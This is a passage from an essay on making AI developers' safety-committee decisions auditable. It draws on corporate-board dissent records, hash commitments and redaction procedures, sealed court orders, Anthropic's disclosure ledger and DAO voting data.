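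OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to follow the same pattern. According to its chair, it held up models more often by requesting data than by formally asking for a delay. A dated list of the committee's data requests would show most of that influence, which a record of named votes would miss.

If management asks the committee only whether to release the model now, Dutta can't vote for longer testing, and the record will make her look more opposed to release than she is. If the minutes listed the alternatives management had considered, readers could tell whether the committee had a real choice.

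These companies are an imperfect guide to an AI developer because the state had a stake in them, and their directors may have behaved differently from those of a private company. The 3.3% figure covers cases in which the board departed from the chief executive's position, so it can't be compared directly with China's 0.27%, which includes cases where a single director abstained. In both countries, though, a published list of votes would consist almost entirely of approvals.

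### American directors who leave

American companies don't publish directors' votes, so researchers study departures instead. But companies have to disclose a disagreement on Form 8-K only when a director leaves over it. In China, nearly nine in ten of the dissenting directors whom Jiang and colleagues followed did not leave before their term ended, which suggests that the American filings miss many disagreements. An American company would have had to disclose such a dispute later if the director refused to stand for re-election because of it, but not if the company simply chose somebody else.

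Investors usually take an independent director's unexpected departure as a warning. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, found that share prices fell when these directors left. Their companies went on to perform worse, and were more likely to restate their earnings and be sued by shareholders.

The departures could have caused these problems by removing a capable supervisor, or the directors could have left because they saw the problems coming. To tell which, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who had died. A death removes a supervisor without indicating anything about the company's prospects, so similar problems should follow if losing a director causes them. The evidence fitted better with directors leaving because they expected trouble.

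Nobody can tell from the filings how often companies conceal disputes, because a company can cite "other commitments" whether or not that is the real reason a director left. But surprise departures predicted restated earnings, which we would not expect if the directors had left only because they were busy. At least some of them probably had doubts about the company that the public never heard.

When a director leaves quietly, the board also stops hearing her objection. In China, Houwen Du's recorded objection gave regulators information they could use. Had he resigned without giving reasons, they would have learned only that he had left. An AI developer that wanted to hear its directors' doubts early would do better to let them dissent on the record and stay.

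### Disagreements that never reach a vote

Directors and managers settle many disputes before the meeting, so those disputes don't appear in the votes. In a summary of their research, Khanna and Ma (2013) suggest that China's rule requiring companies to publish any dissent makes this more common, because it gives companies a strong reason to satisfy their independent directors before the vote. They therefore expect China's record to understate how often directors would dissent under other rules.

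Jiang and colleagues found that, among directors voting on the same proposal, those in their second term were more likely to dissent. But when they compared directors across different companies, the pattern disappeared and even reversed slightly. They infer that managers avoid bringing dubious proposals to directors who are ready to object. A board of determined critics could therefore record fewer dissents than a timid one.

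The number of negative opinions that Du and colleagues found is just as hard to interpret. Directors published 67 in 2006 but only two in each of 2008 and 2009, although the total number of opinions stayed about the same. Companies may have started making better proposals, settling disputes in private or choosing more agreeable directors, or directors may have learned what happened to colleagues who objected. Some of these explanations are good news and others are bad, and the count alone can't distinguish between them.

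Disclosure also affects who dissents, because it most benefits directors who want a reputation for toughness and least benefits those who depend on the current management for their next term. Over time it may also change who gets a seat. Companies with one dominant shareholder had fewer dissents in Jiang and colleagues' sample, possibly because that shareholder had picked directors who wouldn't object. If so, the public would see a unanimous board and have no way to know whom the company had decided not to appoint.

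Two AI developers could each publish twenty unanimous votes to release a model. At the first, the safety committee might have privately sent back six early plans, and management ran more tests before the formal vote. At the second, members with doubts might have kept quiet because the chief executive decides who stays on the committee. Readers could not tell these cases apart from the published votes, even if each member's vote was named.

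To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know what happened before each vote. The first company could publish the dates on which management submitted and withdrew each plan, the tests the committee asked for and the changes that followed. It could do this without revealing who said what, much as Apache publishes the proposals its directors postpone. The second company would have few such events to report, unless it invented them afterwards.

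## Audit trails: making a record complete and hard to alter

A dated list of the release plans that a safety committee had sent back would be of little use if outsiders couldn't tell whether somebody had kept it at the time or written it after an accident. Cryptography can show this with little effort, even while the record stays secret, but it can't ensure that anyone records what happened.

### How to seal a document

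A *hash* is a short code that a standard formula computes from a document. One widely used formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same code. If somebody changes "four days of testing" to "fourteen days of testing", the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the original code.

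Short records need extra protection because people can guess them. If the secretary published the hash of "Dutta: against", anyone could compute the hashes of "Dutta: for" and "Dutta: against" and see which matched. Even the full list of five votes has only 32 possible versions. The usual solution is to add a long random number, called a *salt*, before computing the hash. In *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for auditing elections, officials publish the hash of a ballot's identifier combined with a secret salt, and can later reveal both so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

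Cryptographers call the published code a *commitment*. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares it to a locked box. Nobody can read or change the message inside, and whoever has the key can later open the box in front of witnesses.

### Sealing the 3–2 vote

After its discussion, the imaginary safety committee could ask each member to write down a vote and a short reason, add a salt and give the secretary the hash. Members would show each other what they had written only after the secretary had all five hashes, so the vote would be simultaneous, as on the FDA's drug panels. Dutta would keep her own text and salt. If the company published her hash, she could prove years later exactly what she had objected to, even if the company had lost or edited its copy.

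| When | What the developer does | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|
| During the meeting | Collects sealed votes and reasons, then opens them together | Some online organisations hide votes until the poll closes |
| The same day | Publishes a hash of the full record, with the meeting's number and the release date | Anthropic does this for software flaws |
| The same week | Gives the full text to an auditor or regulator | Financial auditors read board minutes, but not to hold them for publication |
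| Within three weeks | Publishes a summary with the votes and reasons, and marks what it has removed | GiveWell labels redacted papers |
| After five years | Releases the full text | The Federal Reserve does this with its transcripts |

Different organisations use most of these steps separately, but the combination is only a proposal.

The full record should include the papers as well as the votes. If it listed when each member received the test results, readers could eventually check Eng's complaint that his had arrived the evening before. The record should also contain a hash of the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how AI audits use such commitments to stop a company from passing with one model and then giving customers another.

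On the day of the vote, the company could seal only the draft minutes. It would have to seal the approved version separately and eventually release both, which would let readers see what had changed. Keeping the draft conflicts with the common legal advice to destroy drafts.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic already publishes hashes, though not for its board records. It uses its Claude models to find security flaws in other people's software. Publishing the details of a flaw immediately would help criminals, so it publishes a hash first and the details later. Its ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

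Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company publishes details of software flaws in stages. At first, readers see only a hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the flaw's severity. Once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic normally publishes the hashed file, so anyone can check that it matches the hash.

The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic (2026) says that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A hash therefore proves only that the text existed by the time an outsider saw the hash. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied one of the dashboard's totals, 1,596 disclosed flaws, to a public mailing list on 23 May, which provided outside evidence that the figure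 existed by then. If the safety committee sent each new hash to a list like that, readers could take the date from the list's archive instead of trusting the company.

Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, compared the ledger with Anthropic's other figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but he found only 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. He also found that Anthropic had updated the ledger in two large batches, so the disclosure date it gave for a flaw could differ from the day the details appeared. Every hash could therefore be correct even if the totals and dates were misleading. But Garrity could find these discrepancies only because Anthropic had published the ledger. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, explaining that many of the reported flaws were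 duplicates.

The ledger lets Anthropic withdraw an entry before revealing it, in which case the public sees only the hash, the date and a note that Anthropic withdrew it. This is reasonable for a suspected flaw that turns out not to exist, but a safety committee could use the same rule to hide an embarrassing meeting. A committee should therefore be able to add corrections to its records but not withdraw them.

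### What a hash cannot prove

The hash will match the record even if the secretary leaves out Dutta's warning or writes something false. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this limit in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, where they present a design for American courts, which often seal orders that let the police obtain people's data from technology companies. They propose that judges publish a commitment to each sealed order, but say that agreement between the log and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone".

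Their partial solution is to have several parties record the same event. The judge, the police and the company would each publish commitments, so a false entry by one could contradict another's. This fails if the police and the company collude. For the safety committee, the testers could separately seal the results they sent, and each member could seal a note of when those results arrived. A secretary who wanted to change the delivery date would then need the help of several people.

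A meeting missing from the record is harder to detect than an altered entry. Numbering the entries and including the previous entry's hash in each new one would make it hard to remove an entry, but the committee could still hold a meeting without recording it. The public could catch some omissions by checking that every model the company released had a matching entry. That check wouldn't work for a model the committee held back, because the public might never learn that it existed.

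A company could also seal two accounts of the same vote and later open the more flattering one. Allowing only one numbered entry per meeting would prevent that, as long as outsiders saved copies of the list of entries.

Finally, somebody has to open the record. Frankle and colleagues cite the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith, who found that courts often forget sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Smith suggested giving each order a public cover sheet stating why it was sealed and for how long. The system Frankle and colleagues propose would require judges to post at least the date the seal expires. In 2018, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges, so the system was still a proposal.

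### Security, trade secrets and who decides

An AI developer has good reasons to withhold parts of the record. A full account of Dutta's objection might include details of how testers got the model to break into a network, and competitors might learn from the test reports how the company trained the model. The company could keep these passages secret without hiding that they exist.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way to keep records of nuclear weapons that lets the record keeper reveal selected fields of a sealed record, such as a warhead's location, while the others stay hidden. The committee could similarly hash each paragraph of its record with its own salt, then hash the list of resulting codes. If it blacked out nine of 40 paragraphs, readers could check that the other 31 came from the original.

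The company could reasonably black out instructions for attacking a system, real trade secrets, legal advice and the names of junior staff. It would have much less reason to hide the votes, the length of the testing or the conditions of approval. It could publish Costa's ninety-day condition without naming the functions that the condition restricted.

California's SB 53 lets a developer make the first decision about what to redact from the documents it must publish. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

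The sealed court orders show what can go wrong when nobody is in a position to object. People under surveillance don't know about the orders, companies save money by cooperating, and the police avoid appeals that might set a precedent against them. Smith complained that judges had "literally no appellate guidance". A journalist faces a similar problem with a blacked-out paragraph, because it is hard to argue about text you can't read.

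The auditor who holds the full text could contest redactions instead. The developer would propose each redaction, and the auditor would accept or refuse it. The published summary would give a reason and an expiry date for every redaction. If a journalist challenged paragraph 17, the auditor would have to reread it and publish either the text or a fuller explanation within thirty days. The auditor would need protection from dismissal, since a developer that could easily replace its auditor could probably get the redactions it wanted.

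The auditor should also check on delivery that the file matches the published hash, because nobody can reconstruct a lost record from its hash. To reduce the risk of a leak, the company could encrypt the file and split the key among the auditor, a regulator and a university, so that any two of them can open the file but one alone learns nothing. The company then couldn't stop the release if it changed its mind.

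Publishing a hash can reveal information even if nobody opens the record. Frankle and colleagues point out that in a low-crime area, the news that a judge had approved surveillance might be enough to warn a criminal gang. A hash published on an unusual day could likewise reveal an emergency meeting. The committee could avoid this by publishing a hash every week, whether or not it had met.

### Organisations that vote on blockchains

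A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep copies of, so no single operator can quietly rewrite it. Some organisations use one to let holders of their digital tokens vote, usually in proportion to how many tokens they hold. These *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs, have unusually complete voting records.

Complete records have not prevented a few people from holding most of the power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six required holders to register before voting, and on average only 21% of the eligible tokens were registered. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites a study that found turnout as low as 20–30% of token holders on critical votes. At Uniswap,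 which runs a trading system, the largest voter cast an average of 46% of the votes between September 2020 and April 2022, according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025).

These records help outsiders detect abuse. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research that found that managers of proposals traded on inside information and beat the market by 9.5%. But a record can't stop a harmful decision that follows the rules. At Synthetify, someone acquired enough voting power to pass a proposal that transferred the organisation's treasury to themselves.

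Complete data can also mislead. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares Uniswap's token with another one and finds an apparent sixfold gap in how concentrated their ownership is, but the gap reflects how many of its own tokens each organisation holds. A digital wallet also doesn't necessarily represent one person, since someone can own several and an exchange's wallet can hold tokens for thousands of customers.

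Most DAOs show each vote as soon as someone casts it, so people can copy influential voters or wait until the last minute to swing the result. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the same 48 organisations, only the gaming project Illuvium hid votes until the poll closed and then revealed them all. Half of the 48 vote through the platform Snapshot, which offers this feature as *shielded voting*. The Block's *Snapshot to let DAOs hide votes with threshold encryption* explains that Snapshot encrypts votes during the poll, then publishes them beside the voters' wallet addresses.

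The popularity of shielded voting is hard to judge. Karma gives an undated figure of 382 communities. Arbitrum DAO's members supported using it by default in a non-binding poll, *Should the DAO Default to using Shielded Voting for Snapshot Votes?* Loring, who works for a company that helped develop shielded voting, writes in *Shielded Voting for Snapshot* that another organisation, Radiant, switched it off after one vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) concludes that the evidence is still too weak to show how hiding votes changes voters' influence on each other.

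Shutter Network's *Permanent Shielded Voting is Coming to Snapshot* announces a version of shielded voting that would keep individual votes secret forever and publish only the total. That would protect voters from harassment, but if an AI safety committee used it, the public would never learn how each member voted.

Bittensor is an AI network built on a blockchain. Some participants supply AI models, others score the models' work, and the network pays both in tokens. Participants can lock up tokens as *stake*, and those with more stake have more influence over the scores. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) used the public ledger to study 121,567 wallets in the network's 64 sub-networks. In the median sub-network, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the sub-networks, less than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Model suppliers' pay followed their stake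 more closely than their scores.

Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a company in the same field. Their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it values its sub-networks. They measured stakes and rewards, so their figures don't show how anyone voted on a disputed decision or why. A five-member safety committee could get most of the same protection against tampering without a blockchain by sending each hash to a few independent archives.

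### Automatic transcription

Software that transcribes meetings could produce a full record with little effort. Debevoise's *AI Can Draft Board Minutes—But Should It?* (2025), a law firm's guidance for public companies, warns that these transcripts can contain errors and tells the board's secretary to correct the errors before they enter the official records. If the software transcribed "four days" as "fourteen days", Dutta's objection would make no sense.

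Debevoise also notes that some American states require everyone's consent to a recording, and that a company could lose its legal privilege by sharing a transcript too widely. Companies need to know where the software stores its files and whether it deletes them automatically, because they may have a duty to preserve those files for a lawsuit.

*Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes* (Philip-Katyal, 2026), published by an American association of company directors, recommends a formal policy on when to use AI tools. The article's key points include advice to disable or remove AI devices during legal discussions and a warning that transcription may discourage directors from challenging management. The association produced those key points with AI and had its editors check them, much as Debevoise recommends for minutes.

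Neither publication measured the effect on candour, but the warning fits the drop in questions at the Federal Reserve after 1993. A five-year seal wouldn't remove that fear, especially since a court could order the company to produce the transcript sooner.

The sealing procedure works without a transcript. Members would write their own votes and reasons, and the record would include the papers they had received. A secretary could add a page listing the questions members asked and the tests they ordered. If the committee transcribed its meetings, it should seal the raw text the same day and the corrected version later, so that readers could eventually see every correction.
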